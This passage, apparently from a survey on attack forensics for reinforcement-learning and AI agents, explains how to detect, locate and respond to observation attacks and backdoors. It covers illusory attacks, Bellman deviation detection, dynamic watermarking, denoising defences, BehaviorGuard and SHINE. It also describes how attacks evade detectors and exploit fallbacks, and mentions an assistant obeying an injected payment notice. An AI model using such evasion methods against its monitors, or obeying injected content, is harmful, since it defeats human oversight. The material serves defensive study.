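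The evidence that searching helps to locate an error is weaker. On TELBench, where the model has to find the earliest harmful passage in a log, Opus 4.8 went from 3 to 5 correct answers out of 33 with searching, and GPT-5.5 went from 6 to 8. Opus 4.8's gains also disappeared in the longest third of the logs in both TELBench and MegaRCA-Mix.

More questioning lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy on the short logs in the algorithm-generated part of Who&When from 51.6% to 43.7%. The model had nothing left to read, and the extra questions seem to have led it to change correct answers. An investigator should therefore ask for another search only while part of the log remains unread.

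Some of the evidence may be missing from the log. Raj and colleagues point out that many commercial models do not reveal their reasoning, so an error that begins there may become visible only several steps later. In the payment case, the log would show that the assistant read the notice and then changed the record, but not whether it mistook the notice for a genuine message or recognised it as suspicious and obeyed it anyway.

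## When can an attack not be located?

An investigator can locate an attack only if the attacked record differs from a clean one. Some attackers leave no difference because they show the agent a false but entirely plausible run. Other attacks leave a difference that is too small to detect with the available data, or one that could equally have come from a fault or a change in the environment.

### Illusory attacks

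Most perturbation attacks keep each change small. Franzmeyer, Henriques and colleagues (2022), in *Illusionary Attacks on Sequential Decision Makers and Countermeasures*, point out that small changes can still produce an impossible sequence of observations. In a grid world with a pool of lava, an attacker lured the agent into the lava by altering a single position reading, but this made the agent appear to jump diagonally between cells, which it can't do. A second attacker shifted the readings from the start and kept them consistent, so every apparent move was possible. Franzmeyer and colleagues later called this an illusory attack.

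Let $h = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_T)$ be the history of everything the agent observed and did in an episode. An attack is perfectly illusory if every history is as probable with the attack as without it:

$$P_{\text{attack}}(h) = P_{\text{clean}}(h) \quad \text{for all } h$$

A detector that uses only the history must then raise an alarm equally often in attacked and clean episodes. Its AUROC is 0.5, and at a false-alarm rate of 3% it detects 3% of attacks. Better models and more data won't help, and the history contains no evidence about when the attack began.

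Suppose the corridor robot now starts in cell 1 in 60% of runs and in cell 4 in the other 40%. The attacker chooses which starting cell to show and then moves the false reading forward one cell per step. To stay hidden, the attacker must also show each starting cell as often as it occurs in clean runs.

| True start | Start shown to the robot | Share of runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | Cell 4 | 40% | Turns into the stairwell passage |
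| Cell 1 | Cell 1 | 20% | Reaches the charging bay |
| Cell 4 | Cell 1 | 40% | Drives past the charging bay |

The robot reads cell 1 at the start of 60% of runs, as it should, but it reaches the bay in only 20%. An attacker who lied in every run would prevent it from ever reaching the bay, but the robot would then read cell 4 in 60% of runs, which an investigator could notice over many runs. Franzmeyer and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they started the agent at random in one of two cells in the lava world. The attacker used consistent false readings to lure the agent into the lava from one cell. It did not change the readings when the agent started in the other cell, because luring the agent from there would have required showing it an impossible move.

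The illusion depends on the robot's starting cell varying between runs. The original robot always started in cell 1 and moved exactly one cell per step, so an attacker who had to match its clean runs could only have shown it its true position. If the robot's movements are completely predictable, a perfect illusion also can't begin halfway through a run, because the first false reading would be a visible jump.

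Franzmeyer and colleagues built perfect illusions for four simulated control tasks, including CartPole, in which the agent moves a cart to balance a pole. They mirrored the first observation, so a pole leaning left appeared to lean right. From then on, the agent saw only the output of a simulator that started from the mirrored state and responded to the agent's actions. The attack requires symmetrical starting conditions, an accurate simulator, control over every observation and knowledge of the agent's actions, a combination few real attackers would have.

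### Nearly perfect illusions

The relaxed version, an ε-illusory attack, allows a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most $\epsilon$ between the clean and attacked distributions. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, then limits every detector that works from one episode's history:

$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate} \le \sqrt{\epsilon / 2}$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0.02, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 3% can catch at most 13% of attacked episodes. But the divergence can add up over episodes, so an attacker who keeps using a nearly perfect illusion may eventually be detected.

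Franzmeyer and colleagues trained such attackers with reinforcement learning. They rewarded the attacker for reducing the victim's reward and penalized it for showing observations that did not follow from the previous observation and the victim's action. They say the true divergence is hard to estimate, so they used the average squared error over the last 50 steps instead. The trained attacks therefore have no guaranteed $\epsilon$, and the evidence that they are hard to detect is experimental.

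The detector in these experiments scores each step with a learned model of the environment's dynamics and adds up the scores with CUSUM. Franzmeyer and colleagues set its threshold so that it raises an alarm in about 3% of clean episodes. The table gives the share of episodes in which the detector raised an alarm, followed by the victim's average reward. The ordinary attack is trained to do as much damage as possible without having to look plausible.

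| Task | No attack | Ordinary attack | ε-illusory attack | Perfectly illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3.2%, −189 | 100%, −1,387 | 3.6%, −980 | 3.0%, −1,205 |
| CartPole | 3.2%, 500 | 100%, 9 | 3.7%, 11 | 3.1%, 30 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.1%, 2,595 | 100%, −1,644 | 0%, −241 | 2.9%, 6 |
| Hopper | 2.8%, 958 | 95.6%, −762 | 1.6%, −261 | 3.1%, 679 |

The detector does no better than chance against the perfect illusions, as the theory predicts. However, these attacks sometimes do much less damage than ordinary ones. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot lost less than a third of its reward under the perfect illusion, while the ordinary attack made its reward negative.

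The trained illusions were almost as hard to detect, but the zero for HalfCheetah is odd because a perfect illusion should raise alarms as often as clean runs do. The attacker was rewarded for predictable observations, so it may have made them more predictable than real ones. A detector that also flagged unusually low scores might catch this attack.

People did no better at detecting illusory attacks. Ten graduate students watched short clips of Pendulum and CartPole and judged whether each showed the same system as an introductory video. They flagged 81% of clips with the ordinary attack, 32% of those with an ε-illusory attack and 34% of clean clips, so they could not tell illusory attacks from normal behaviour. With ten participants, the study could easily have missed a small difference, but a supervisor who flags a third of normal clips would be of little use anyway.

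### Bellman deviation detection

An attacker without an accurate simulator has to learn one, and errors in the learned simulator may reveal the attack. Rani and Franceschetti study this case in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their attacker first watches the system to learn its dynamics, then takes control of it and shows the agent a false run generated by the learned simulator.

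The agent has no model of the environment, but it has learned approximate Q-values, $\hat{Q}$. By the Bellman equation, the correct Q-value of an action equals the average reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The agent can therefore compute its temporal-difference error at each step:

$$d_t = \hat{Q}(s_t, a_t) - r_t - \gamma \hat{V}(s_{t+1}), \qquad \hat{V}(s) = \max_a \hat{Q}(s, a)$$

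A single error is weak evidence of an attack because rewards and transitions are partly random. Bellman deviation detection therefore averages the errors for each state-action pair, ignoring pairs the agent has rarely visited. It raises an alarm if any of these averages exceeds $(1+\gamma)\epsilon$ in absolute value. Here $\epsilon$ is an upper bound on the error in the agent's Q-values, not the $\epsilon$ of illusory attacks.

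False dynamics shift these averages. The minimum value drift is the smallest shift for any state-action pair:

$$\Phi_{\min} = \min_{s,a} \left| \sum_{s'} \left[ p(s' \mid s,a) - \hat{p}(s' \mid s,a) \right] \left[ r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s') \right] \right|$$

The true transition probabilities are $p$, the attacker's estimates are $\hat{p}$, and $V^*$ is the value of a state under the best policy. Suppose driving forward succeeds 95% of the time, the attacker estimates 70%, and success is worth 10 more than failure. The drift for that action is then 0.25 × 10 = 2.5.

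Without an attack, the averages can still differ from zero because the Q-values are inaccurate. The error in $\hat{Q}$ contributes at most $\epsilon$ and the error in $\hat{V}$ at most $\gamma\epsilon$, so no average exceeds $(1+\gamma)\epsilon$ once there are enough data. Under attack, these errors can cancel part of the drift, but the averages are still at least $\Phi_{\min} - (1+\gamma)\epsilon$. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the alarm threshold is 0.95:

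| Situation | Size of the averages | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | At most 0.95 | No |
| Attack with a minimum drift of 2.5 | At least 1.55 | Yes |
| Attack with a minimum drift of 1.5 | At least 0.55 | Not guaranteed |

Detection without false alarms is guaranteed when the lower limit under attack is above the upper limit for clean runs, which requires

$$\Phi_{\min} > 2(1+\gamma)\epsilon$$

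In the example, the minimum drift must exceed 1.9. The guarantee holds with high probability as the number of observations grows without bound.

Rani and Franceschetti prove that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient for their algorithm to guarantee detection whatever policy the agent follows. They don't prove that it is necessary for every detector, and another detector would succeed in some simple cases. Suppose an attacker's model confuses two equally valuable cells. The drift is then zero, but a defender with enough clean data could notice that the robot reaches one cell too often and the other too rarely.

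The paper's algorithm can detect an attack even when the condition fails. If the attacker's model is correct for just one state-action pair, the minimum drift is zero, but the algorithm may still raise an alarm at a pair where the model is badly wrong.

### Who has learned more?

The condition compares the defender's knowledge with the attacker's. The error in the attacker's model shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t_b}$, where $t_b$ is the time spent watching. To keep up, the error in the agent's Q-values has to shrink at the same rate. Rani and Franceschetti show that the agent's training time $t_a$ must then grow in proportion to

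$$t_b \, \frac{(1+\gamma)^2}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

If the attacker watches for ten times as long, the agent needs about ten times as much training. An agent that plans far ahead also needs much more training to detect the same attacker, because the fraction rises from about 9 for a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.4$ to 3,610 for $\gamma = 0.9$. If the agent stops learning when it is deployed, an attacker can keep watching until the agent has lost its advantage.

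Rani and Franceschetti also claim that no algorithm can do better than training time proportional to $t_b$. But their proof relies on the condition for their own algorithm, so it doesn't establish the limit for other kinds of detector.

They tested the method on a random walk with 11 positions and $\gamma = 0.4$, with 1,000 trials for each combination of learning times. The boundary between likely and unlikely detection was roughly a straight line, as the theory predicts. The problem is much harder for an agent that uses a neural network and camera images, because it may never visit exactly the same state twice. They leave deep reinforcement learning to future work.

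### Late and intermittent attacks

The guarantee covers attacks that begin long after monitoring does, but only because the visits recorded before the attack eventually have a negligible effect on the average. Suppose the agent visits a state-action pair 900 times before an attack with a drift of 2.5 begins. After 100 attacked visits, the average has shifted by only 0.25. The shift exceeds the required 1.9 after about 2,850 attacked visits.

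When the alarm sounds, the investigator can't tell whether a small drift was present all along or a larger one began recently. Averaging over a recent window would help narrow down when the drift began, but each average would include fewer visits and be noisier, and the theorem would no longer apply.

If the attacker strikes at only a fraction $\nu$ of the steps, clean steps dilute the drift permanently and the condition becomes

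$$\nu \, \Phi_{\min} > 2(1+\gamma)\epsilon$$

With a drift of 2.5 and the same values of $\gamma$ and $\epsilon$, detection is guaranteed only if the attacker attacks more than 76% of steps. If the attacker attacks 5% of steps, the drift must exceed 38 to guarantee detection. This is a serious limitation because attacking a few well-chosen steps can be enough to make an agent fail.

### Attacks that evade particular detectors

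An attack that existing detectors miss may still be detectable in principle. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu et al., 2026) trained a neural network to base each perturbation on earlier states and perturbations as well as the current state, so the perturbations are correlated over time. Two existing detectors flagged 45% and 35% of the states it altered in Pong, compared with 83% and 77% of those altered by FGSM.

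The correlation may not explain why the attack was hard to detect, because another attack that ignores past perturbations scored just as low. He, Yu and colleagues report no false-alarm rates for these tests, so it is unclear how much better than chance the detectors did. Both detectors judged states one at a time, but a detector that follows the sequence might even benefit from the correlation, since successive perturbations would provide related evidence.

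Hiding an attack from a detector can also weaken the attack, as Guo and Huang found when they tried to hide backdoors from PolicyGuard. Only attacks that keep the attacked distribution identical to the clean one evade every detector that works from the agent's history.

### Attack, fault or unfamiliar conditions?

A defender who correctly finds abnormal steps may still be wrong about the cause. If a loose cable adds 3 to the corridor robot's position reading, it produces the same record as the attacker would. The defender can identify the false readings but cannot tell from those readings alone whether someone caused them deliberately.

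When a loose cable and an attack produce the same false readings, the more likely cause depends on how often each occurs. If the cable comes loose in one run in 100 and an attacker produces these readings in one run in 10,000, a run with these readings is about 100 times more likely to involve a loose cable than an attack.

The timing of the errors can also help distinguish an attack from a fault, since a fault usually has no connection with the agent's goals. Suppose 5% of a robot's steps are critical and three separate errors all occur at critical steps. The probability of this is one in 8,000 if faults occur at random, but it is certain if an attacker strikes only at critical steps. The odds were 100 to 1 in favour of a fault, and are now 80 to 1 in favour of an attack. But this reasoning can go wrong if critical steps also put more strain on the hardware. For example, a cable might come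 loose whenever the robot turns sharply.

Changes in the environment cause a similar problem. Bellman deviation detection assumes that the true transition probabilities are the ones the agent trained on. If a floor becomes slippery, the new probabilities shift the averages just as an attacker's false ones would, and the algorithm reports a breach. Rani and Franceschetti leave detecting such changes to future work.

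CUSUM has the same weakness. Suppose a wet floor makes the corridor robot's wheels slip, and the standardised gap between position and odometry is 1.5 at every step. With the earlier noise allowance of 1 and threshold of 2.5, the total rises by 0.5 per step and the alarm sounds at the sixth step without an attack. Raising the allowance to 2 would prevent this false alarm, but the gaps of 2.1 and 2.6 in the original attack would then bring the total to only 0.7, and CUSUM would miss the attack.

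There is little evidence about how often this happens. The 3% false-alarm rate in Franzmeyer and colleagues' experiments comes from clean episodes in an unchanged simulator, so it could be much higher with a worn motor or a strong wind. Dash and colleagues' drone diagnosis raised few false alarms in simulated wind, but was tested on only 20 such missions. Unfamiliar opponents may cause more false alarms, since ordinary sumo players produced unusual activations in Gleave and colleagues' tests.

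Before using a detector, a defender should test it on harmless changes, such as new lighting, worn parts and unfamiliar opponents, and report the false alarms from these tests separately. A low false-alarm rate on runs like the training data is poor evidence that the rate will stay low in conditions the agent has never encountered.

### Independent evidence

Franzmeyer and colleagues' impossibility result applies to what the agent observes and does. Information that the attacker can't control, sometimes including the failure itself, may still expose the attack. If the owner finds the robot in the stairwell while its log shows it in the charging bay, the owner knows that something went wrong but can't tell from the log when it happened.

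An independent sensor can provide better evidence. Franzmeyer and colleagues call unaltered observations "realism feedback". In one of their grid worlds, an agent navigated by two coloured tiles, and the attacker could change where the tiles appeared to be but not where the walls appeared to be. The agent could have noticed that the tiles appeared at the wrong distance from the walls and navigated by the walls instead. The researchers recommend that agents actively look for such evidence, but they did not train one to do so.

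Redundant sensors help only if they measure something that is wrong in the illusion. In the example with two starting cells, wheel odometry doesn't help because it counts cells from the start, and the false readings advance by the correct amount at each step. A laser aimed at the end wall measures the robot's actual position. If it identifies the starting cell correctly in 95% of runs, it agrees with the position sensor in 95% of clean runs but only 23% of attacked ones.

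A defender can also add private randomness to the agent's actions. *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) considers a malicious sensor with access to the agent's commands. The sensor can invent measurements whose noise nobody can distinguish from real noise. If the actuator adds a small random signal that the sensor doesn't have access to, only true measurements will reflect that signal.

Suppose the robot normally moves one cell per step, and the defender secretly makes its motor add or subtract 0.1 cells at random. Noise in the robot's movement has a standard deviation of 0.1 cells. At each step, the defender multiplies the secret change by the difference between the reported movement and one cell. The average product is 0.01 if the sensor reports the real movement and 0 if its readings are fake. After 25 steps, the random error in this average is about 0.002, so the two cases are easy to tell apart.

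The extra movement makes the robot less precise, so the defender has to choose carefully how much to add. *DynaMark* (2025), a method for machine tools, uses reinforcement learning to adjust the random signal during operation, based on the latest measurements and the detector's confidence that an attack is under way.

Private randomness can also help to find the onset. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) updates the probability $q_j$ that an attack has begun by step $j$, assuming that one occurs at some point:

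$$\tilde{q}_j = q_{j-1} + (1 - q_{j-1})\,h_j, \qquad q_j = \frac{\tilde{q}_j f_A}{(1 - \tilde{q}_j) f_0 + \tilde{q}_j f_A}$$

Here $h_j$ is the probability that the attack begins at step $j$ if it hasn't already begun, and $f_A$ and $f_0$ are the likelihoods of the latest evidence with and without an attack under way. If $h_j$ is 0.01 and each new piece of evidence is 20 times more likely under attack, the probability that an attack is under way rises from zero to 17%, 81% and 99% over three steps. Such a rise suggests that the attack began recently, whereas Bellman deviation detection gives only an average over the whole record.

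The secret signal works only if the attacker cannot read it. Franzmeyer and colleagues' attacker sees the agent's actions and feeds them into the simulator, so any random movement in those actions would also appear in the false observations. The actuator therefore has to add the signal after the last point where the attacker can read the command.

Trusted logs are the most direct remedy when an attacker alters data between the sensor and the agent. If a camera stores a digitally signed copy of each frame before sending it, the investigator can compare the sent and received versions, as with messages between agents. The first difference shows when the attack began, and the differences together identify every compromised step, even if the false frames looked plausible. If the attacker deceives the sensor itself, the two versions will match, so the investigator needs another sensor that the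 attacker did not deceive.

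## What can be done once the attack has been located?

A defender who catches an attack during a run has to decide what the agent should do at the current step. To make that decision, the defender only needs to know that the input or the action is probably compromised. After the run, an engineer can change the agent or the system around it, and the reason the attack did harm also matters.

### Choosing a response at the current step

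If a detector flags the corridor robot's false reading at step 4, the defender can make the robot ignore the reading, reconstruct it, override the action or stop. The table also shows what each response would do after a false alarm at cell 7, where the robot should turn left.

| Response | Attack at cell 4 | False alarm at cell 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the reading and repeat the last action | Drives on safely | Drives past the charging bay |
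| Replace the reading with the odometry estimate | Drives on safely | Turns into the bay |
| Override the action with the usual one for that time step | Drives on safely | Turns into the bay, if the robot is on schedule |
| Stop | Stays safe | Blocks the corridor until someone resets it |

Reconstruction works well in both cases, but only while the odometry is correct. Stopping is a reasonable last resort for a slow robot on a flat floor, but not for a drone.

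### Detection with denoising

Lin and colleagues' frame substitution reconstructs images in video games. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) presents a similar defence for simulated robots. It keeps the trained policy and puts two variational autoencoders in front of it. These are neural networks that compress an input into a short, partly random code and then rebuild it. Both also retain information from earlier observations.

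The detector learns to rebuild observations from clean runs. It flags an observation $o_t$ if any entry differs from the rebuilt version $o'_t$ by more than a threshold $C$:

$$\max_i |o_{t,i} - o'_{t,i}| > C$$

The denoiser learns to turn attacked observations back into clean ones, and the policy uses the denoiser's output only at flagged steps. To get examples of attacks for training, Xiong and colleagues record clean runs and compute the perturbations afterwards, so they can collect the data without making a robot fall.

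The denoiser was trained on two attacks. One pushes the policy's action as far as possible from its normal choice, and the other leads the policy to an action with a low Q-value. The tests also included two attacks not used in training: an attacker trained by reinforcement learning and a planner that steers the agent through a series of bad actions.

The tests used policies trained with PPO and TD3 on five simulated walking and running robots. The table gives rewards for the PPO policies. "Worst" means the lowest reward under any of the four attacks. ATLA is a form of adversarial training, in which the agent learns while under attack.

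| Task | No defence, worst | Denoising, no attack | Denoising, worst | ATLA, no attack | ATLA, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 217 | 3,201 | 2,615 | 3,220 | 1,761 |
| Walker2d | −38 | 3,980 | 1,393 | 3,819 | 1,430 |
| HalfCheetah | 274 | 7,634 | 3,765 | 6,294 | 4,617 |
| Ant | −351 | 5,538 | 1,042 | 5,313 | 3,765 |
| Humanoid | 396 | 4,429 | 1,695 | 4,108 | 2,719 |

Denoising helps a great deal and has little downside when there is no attack. The detector classified at least 95% of clean observations correctly, and a false alarm does little damage because the denoiser returns something close to the true observation. But ATLA had a better worst case than denoising in four of the five tasks. With the TD3 policies, denoising had the better worst case in four of the five. Most of the TD3 policies earned higher rewards to begin with, so those results are weaker evidence for the defence.

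In the adaptive attacks, the attacker had access to both networks and searched for perturbations that the detector would rebuild accurately and that would still mislead the policy after denoising. In the worst case, the defended agent's reward fell by a further 28%.

However, the agent earned more reward under the adaptive attack than under the ordinary one in 23 of the 40 combinations of task, policy and attack. Xiong and colleagues explain that the networks' randomness makes a joint attack difficult. But an attacker who knows about the defence can always use the ordinary attack instead, so the search for better perturbations must often have failed, and a stronger search might do more damage.

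### The causal inference Q-network

*Training a Resilient Q-network against Observational Interference* (Yang, Hung and colleagues, 2022) trains the agent itself to deal with corrupted observations. During training, each observation is corrupted with a fixed probability, and the agent receives a label $i_t$ that is 1 if the observation is corrupted and 0 otherwise. The agent learns to estimate this label because it will not have the true one after deployment.

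The agent compresses each observation into a list of numbers and combines recent lists and labels into a summary $h_t$. One of two networks then computes the Q-values:

$$Q(h_t, a) = \begin{cases} f_{\text{corrupt}}(h_t, a) & \text{if } i_t = 1 \\ f_{\text{clean}}(h_t, a) & \text{if } i_t = 0 \end{cases}$$

After deployment, the estimated label determines which network the agent uses. The network for corrupted observations can learn to rely on earlier observations, so the agent doesn't have to reconstruct the missing input.

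Yang and colleagues tested this in four environments: CartPole with numerical readings, CartPole with images, LunarLander and a 3D banana-collecting game. The interference was random noise, FGSM perturbations, or blank or frozen observations. The baselines included an ordinary Q-network trained on the same interference, one that also received the estimated label as an input, and one that repeated its last trusted action whenever it detected interference.

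With 20% of observations corrupted, the new agent did better than all the baselines. Repeating the last trusted action was competitive in some environments and poor in others, as we would expect from the corridor robot table.

In numerical CartPole, Yang and colleagues also measured how often the agent chose the action it would have chosen on a clean observation. With 20% FGSM interference, their agent did so 98.5% of the time and the ordinary Q-network 9.7%. The second figure is hard to interpret because, if four observations in five are clean, an agent should make at least some of its decisions on entirely clean input. Perhaps its input covered many past observations, or the test used only corrupted ones.

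The agent also needs to train on the kind of interference it will face. A version built for several kinds of interference reached the target score of 195 in CartPole after training on both noise and FGSM. After training on noise alone, it scored 154 against FGSM and 96 when the two were mixed. The interference occurred at random steps, and Yang and colleagues' main tests included no attacker trying to fool the label estimate, so their results are better evidence about faulty sensors than about a determined attacker.

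### Suppressing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

Repairing observations doesn't help much if the agent has a backdoor and the trigger is a real event. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, therefore monitor the agent's action probabilities. Let $p_{t,k}$ be the probability of action $k$ at step $t$, and let $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ be the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean runs. The drift score is

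$$D_t = \frac{1}{2} \sum_k \left( \frac{p_{t,k} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k} \right)^2$$

BehaviorGuard raises an alarm when scores stay above the 95th percentile of clean scores for five consecutive steps. While the alarm lasts, BehaviorGuard replaces each action with probability 0.5. The replacement is the action the agent most often took at the same time step in clean runs.

The corridor robot shows why a single score is not enough. In a clean run it turns left at one step in seven, so a turn scores 6 and driving straight on scores about 0.17. The formula ignores the state, so a turn gets the same score at the charging bay as at the stairwell passage. Waiting for five high scores removes many false alarms, but the robot would have fallen by then. The rule suits failures that develop slowly, like those of Guo and Huang's backdoored agents.

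Yu and colleagues compared BehaviorGuard with SHINE and with direct retraining, which continues the agent's training in the poisoned environment. In each cell below, the first number is the result without the trigger and the second is the result with it. The results are win rates for You-Shall-Not-Pass and average scores for the other games.

| Defence | Breakout | Pong | You-Shall-Not-Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
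| None | 445 / 33 | 16.9 / 2.1 | 49% / 18% |
| Direct retraining | 435 / 309 | 7.1 / 3.0 | 37% / 28% |
| SHINE | 506 / 571 | 18.2 / 17.9 | 48% / 47% |
| BehaviorGuard | 465 / 518 | 18.5 / 18.2 | 51% / 48% |

BehaviorGuard does about as well as SHINE in two of these games without identifying the trigger or retraining the agent. It took 35 minutes, including 1,000 test episodes, compared with 6.75 hours for SHINE. It recovered all of the performance lost to backdoors planted with less conspicuous false rewards, while SHINE recovered 72%.

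Oddly, in Breakout the defended agent scored higher with the trigger than the undefended agent did without it. Retraining could explain this for SHINE, but BehaviorGuard only replaces some actions using a schedule of actions from earlier runs, and there is no obvious reason for that to improve play.

The timetable is also the method's main weakness. It works if every run unfolds the same way, but a robot that starts two cells further along will receive actions meant for a different position. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may need recalibration when opponents or policies change, and they leave for future work the case of attackers who deliberately keep the drift low.

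### When is an alarm worth acting on?

All of these defences sometimes intervene at clean steps. Suppose that overriding a clean step costs 1, missing a harmful compromised step costs 50, and the fallback prevents all the harm. If the probability of compromise is $p$, the defender should act when

$$50p > 1 - p, \qquad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{1}{51} \approx 2\%$$

A defender may therefore be right to act on an alarm that is probably false. With PolicyGuard's recall of 75.3% and false-positive rate of 10.1%, only 7% of alarms are true when 1% of steps are compromised, but that is still well above the 2% threshold. If only one step in a thousand is compromised, 0.7% of alarms are true and the defender should ignore them. The table gives the expected cost over 10,000 steps, assuming that every compromised step is harmful.

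| Share of steps compromised | Never intervene | Intervene at every alarm | Intervene at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,000 | 2,235 | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 1,132 | 9,990 |

With these costs, the detector is useful when more than about 0.27% of steps are compromised. A defender rarely knows this share, so it helps to check whether other plausible values would change the decision.

The losses also vary from step to step. In the earlier example with action values, the worst action caused a loss of 0.3 in an open corridor and 60 at the stairwell passage. If an override causes a loss of 1, the threshold is 77% in the corridor and 1.6% at the passage. The defender could therefore use measures of how critical a state is to set the alarm threshold, provided that they are computed from a trustworthy estimate of the state.

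A weaker fallback raises the threshold. If the fallback prevents only half the harm in the original example, the defender should wait until $p$ exceeds about 4%.

### When the attacker wants the alarm to sound

An attacker may be able to exploit the fallback itself. If the robot stops at every alarm, an obvious false reading is enough to keep it from working. If it repeats its last action, the attacker can set off the alarm at cell 7 and make the robot miss the charging bay. If it switches to odometry, the attacker can make the position sensor look broken and then feed the robot subtler false readings through the odometry.

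A low threshold makes it easier for an attacker to trigger an override, because it takes very little suspicion. The defender should therefore set the threshold using the loss from an override at the worst moment an attacker could cause one, rather than at an average clean step. If that loss is 20 instead of 1, the threshold rises from 2% to 29%.

The studies above offer little evidence about this risk. Xiong and colleagues' adaptive attack comes closest, since it is designed to mislead the policy through the denoiser. But it is also designed to avoid triggering the detector, whereas an attacker who wants to exploit the fallback would try to trigger it.

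### Repairing decisions with EDGE

After a lost run, an engineer can try to fix the decisions that caused the loss. Guo and colleagues did this with EDGE, their method for finding critical steps. They replayed each lost episode ten times with random actions at five consecutive critical steps. Whenever a replay ended in a win, they stored its states and random actions in a table. In later games, the agent used the stored action if it reached a nearly identical state and otherwise followed its original policy.

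Over 500 games, the win rate rose by only 2.8 percentage points in Pong, 2.9 in You-Shall-Not-Pass and 1.2 in Kick-And-Defend. By contrast, random actions at the steps EDGE identified as critical had lowered the win rate by 35 to 65 points. Finding a step where a mistake does serious harm is much easier than finding a better action for that step. The table also covers only states that the agent revisits, and some of the stored actions may have won by luck.

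A second experiment did better because it changed what the agent could see. The agent was the runner in You-Shall-Not-Pass, and its opponent was trained with Gleave and colleagues' method. Guo and colleagues hid the opponent from the runner at the critical steps of lost games, when the opponent was deliberately falling over. The runner's win rate rose by 35 percentage points, compared with 9 to 25 points when other explanation methods chose the steps.

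This is good evidence that locating the harmful steps can help. Hiding the opponent only at selected steps should also harm the agent's play against normal opponents less than hiding it for the whole game, which is what Gleave and colleagues did. But the reported gain is against the adversary, so an engineer would have to test the effect against normal opponents.

### Retraining with SHINE

Once SHINE has recovered a trigger, it can sort observations into clean and triggered ones. Yuan and colleagues use this to retrain the agent without a clean environment. The new policy $\hat{\pi}$ should earn more where the attacker is active, but behave like the old policy $\pi$ on clean observations:

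$$\max_{\hat{\pi}} L_\pi(\hat{\pi}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \hat{\pi})\right] \le \epsilon, \quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \hat{\pi})\right] \le \epsilon$$

Here $L_\pi$ estimates the new policy's reward in the poisoned environment from the old policy's advantages. The first limit keeps the new policy close enough to the old one for this estimate to remain accurate, and the second protects normal performance.

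Yuan and colleagues claim to guarantee that the new policy earns at least as much reward as the old one in the poisoned environment, and that its reward in the clean environment changes by at most a constant times the largest divergence between the two policies on any clean state. The first guarantee follows from an established result about policy updates, which also uses the largest divergence. But the retraining algorithm limits only the average divergence, so the policy could change a lot in a rare state without exceeding the limit.

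The second guarantee also cannot hold for all small changes with any fixed constant. Suppose an agent makes one choice between actions worth 1 and 0. Raising the probability of the better action from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the expected reward by 0.01 but gives a divergence of only 0.0002, so the constant must be at least 50. If the probability rises by only 0.001, the constant must be at least 500. A bound based on the square root of the divergence holds, so limiting the divergence is still sensible, but doing so protects clean performance less than the theorem implies.

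In Pong, SHINE raised the backdoored agent's average score in the poisoned environment from −0.01 to 0.73, while direct retraining raised it to 0.03. In the clean environment, the agent scored 0.68 before retraining, 0.73 after SHINE, and 0.29 after direct retraining. SHINE also left the performance of agents without backdoors largely unchanged, so a user can apply it without first proving that a backdoor exists.

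Yu and colleagues also found SHINE highly effective in Atari games, unlike Sze-Ann Chen and colleagues, who could not match its reported performance.

### Restarting training from critical states

An agent that always starts training from the same place may rarely practise the situations that matter most. *RICE* (2024) uses StateMask to find critical states in an agent's runs, then trains the agent from a mix of these and its normal starting states. It also rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, so that the agent explores alternatives to its usual behaviour. The paper claims that this mix of starting states gives a tighter bound on regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return.

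The corridor robot could start some training episodes at (4, 1), just inside the stairwell passage, and learn to reverse. The robot never visits that cell in a clean run, so the engineer would have to find it in the record of the attack. This seems a natural way to use a located attack, although *RICE* addresses stalled training rather than attacks. It also requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state.

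### Training for the possibility of deception

An engineer can also prepare an agent for attacks that nobody has located. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, start from the fact that an agent under attack doesn't know the true state. The adversarial counterfactual error is

$$V(s_o) - U(b)$$

where $V(s_o)$ is the expected return if the observed state $s_o$ is true and there is no attacker. $U(b)$ is the expected return under attack, given a belief $b$, which assigns a probability to each possible true state. A large error means that the agent's situation is much worse than it looks.

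To form the belief, Belaire and colleagues consider states close to the observed one and ask whether an attacker in each would have chosen to show $s_o$. Let $\nu(s)$ be the most disruptive false observation available in state $s$. Each state gets the score

$$z(s) = \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(s_o) \,\|\, \pi(s))}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(\nu(s)) \,\|\, \pi(s))}, \qquad b(s) \propto e^{z(s)}$$

The score is near 1 if $s_o$ disrupts the policy almost as much as the best attack would, and near 0 if a much better attack was available, in which case the state is a less likely explanation. For two candidate states with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the belief assigns probabilities of 69% and 31%.

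The exact error is hard to compute, so training uses a running estimate $\hat{\delta}_t$ of how much reward the agent would lose because the true state differs from the observed one. It subtracts a multiple of this from the usual advantage:

$$A_t' = \hat{A}_t - \lambda \hat{\delta}_t$$

The agent therefore learns to avoid situations where a false observation would be harmful. A robot trained this way might keep to the side of the corridor away from the stairs. The belief affects only training. In the main version, the deployed policy still acts on the current observation alone, so the method adds no alarm and doesn't show when an attack happened.

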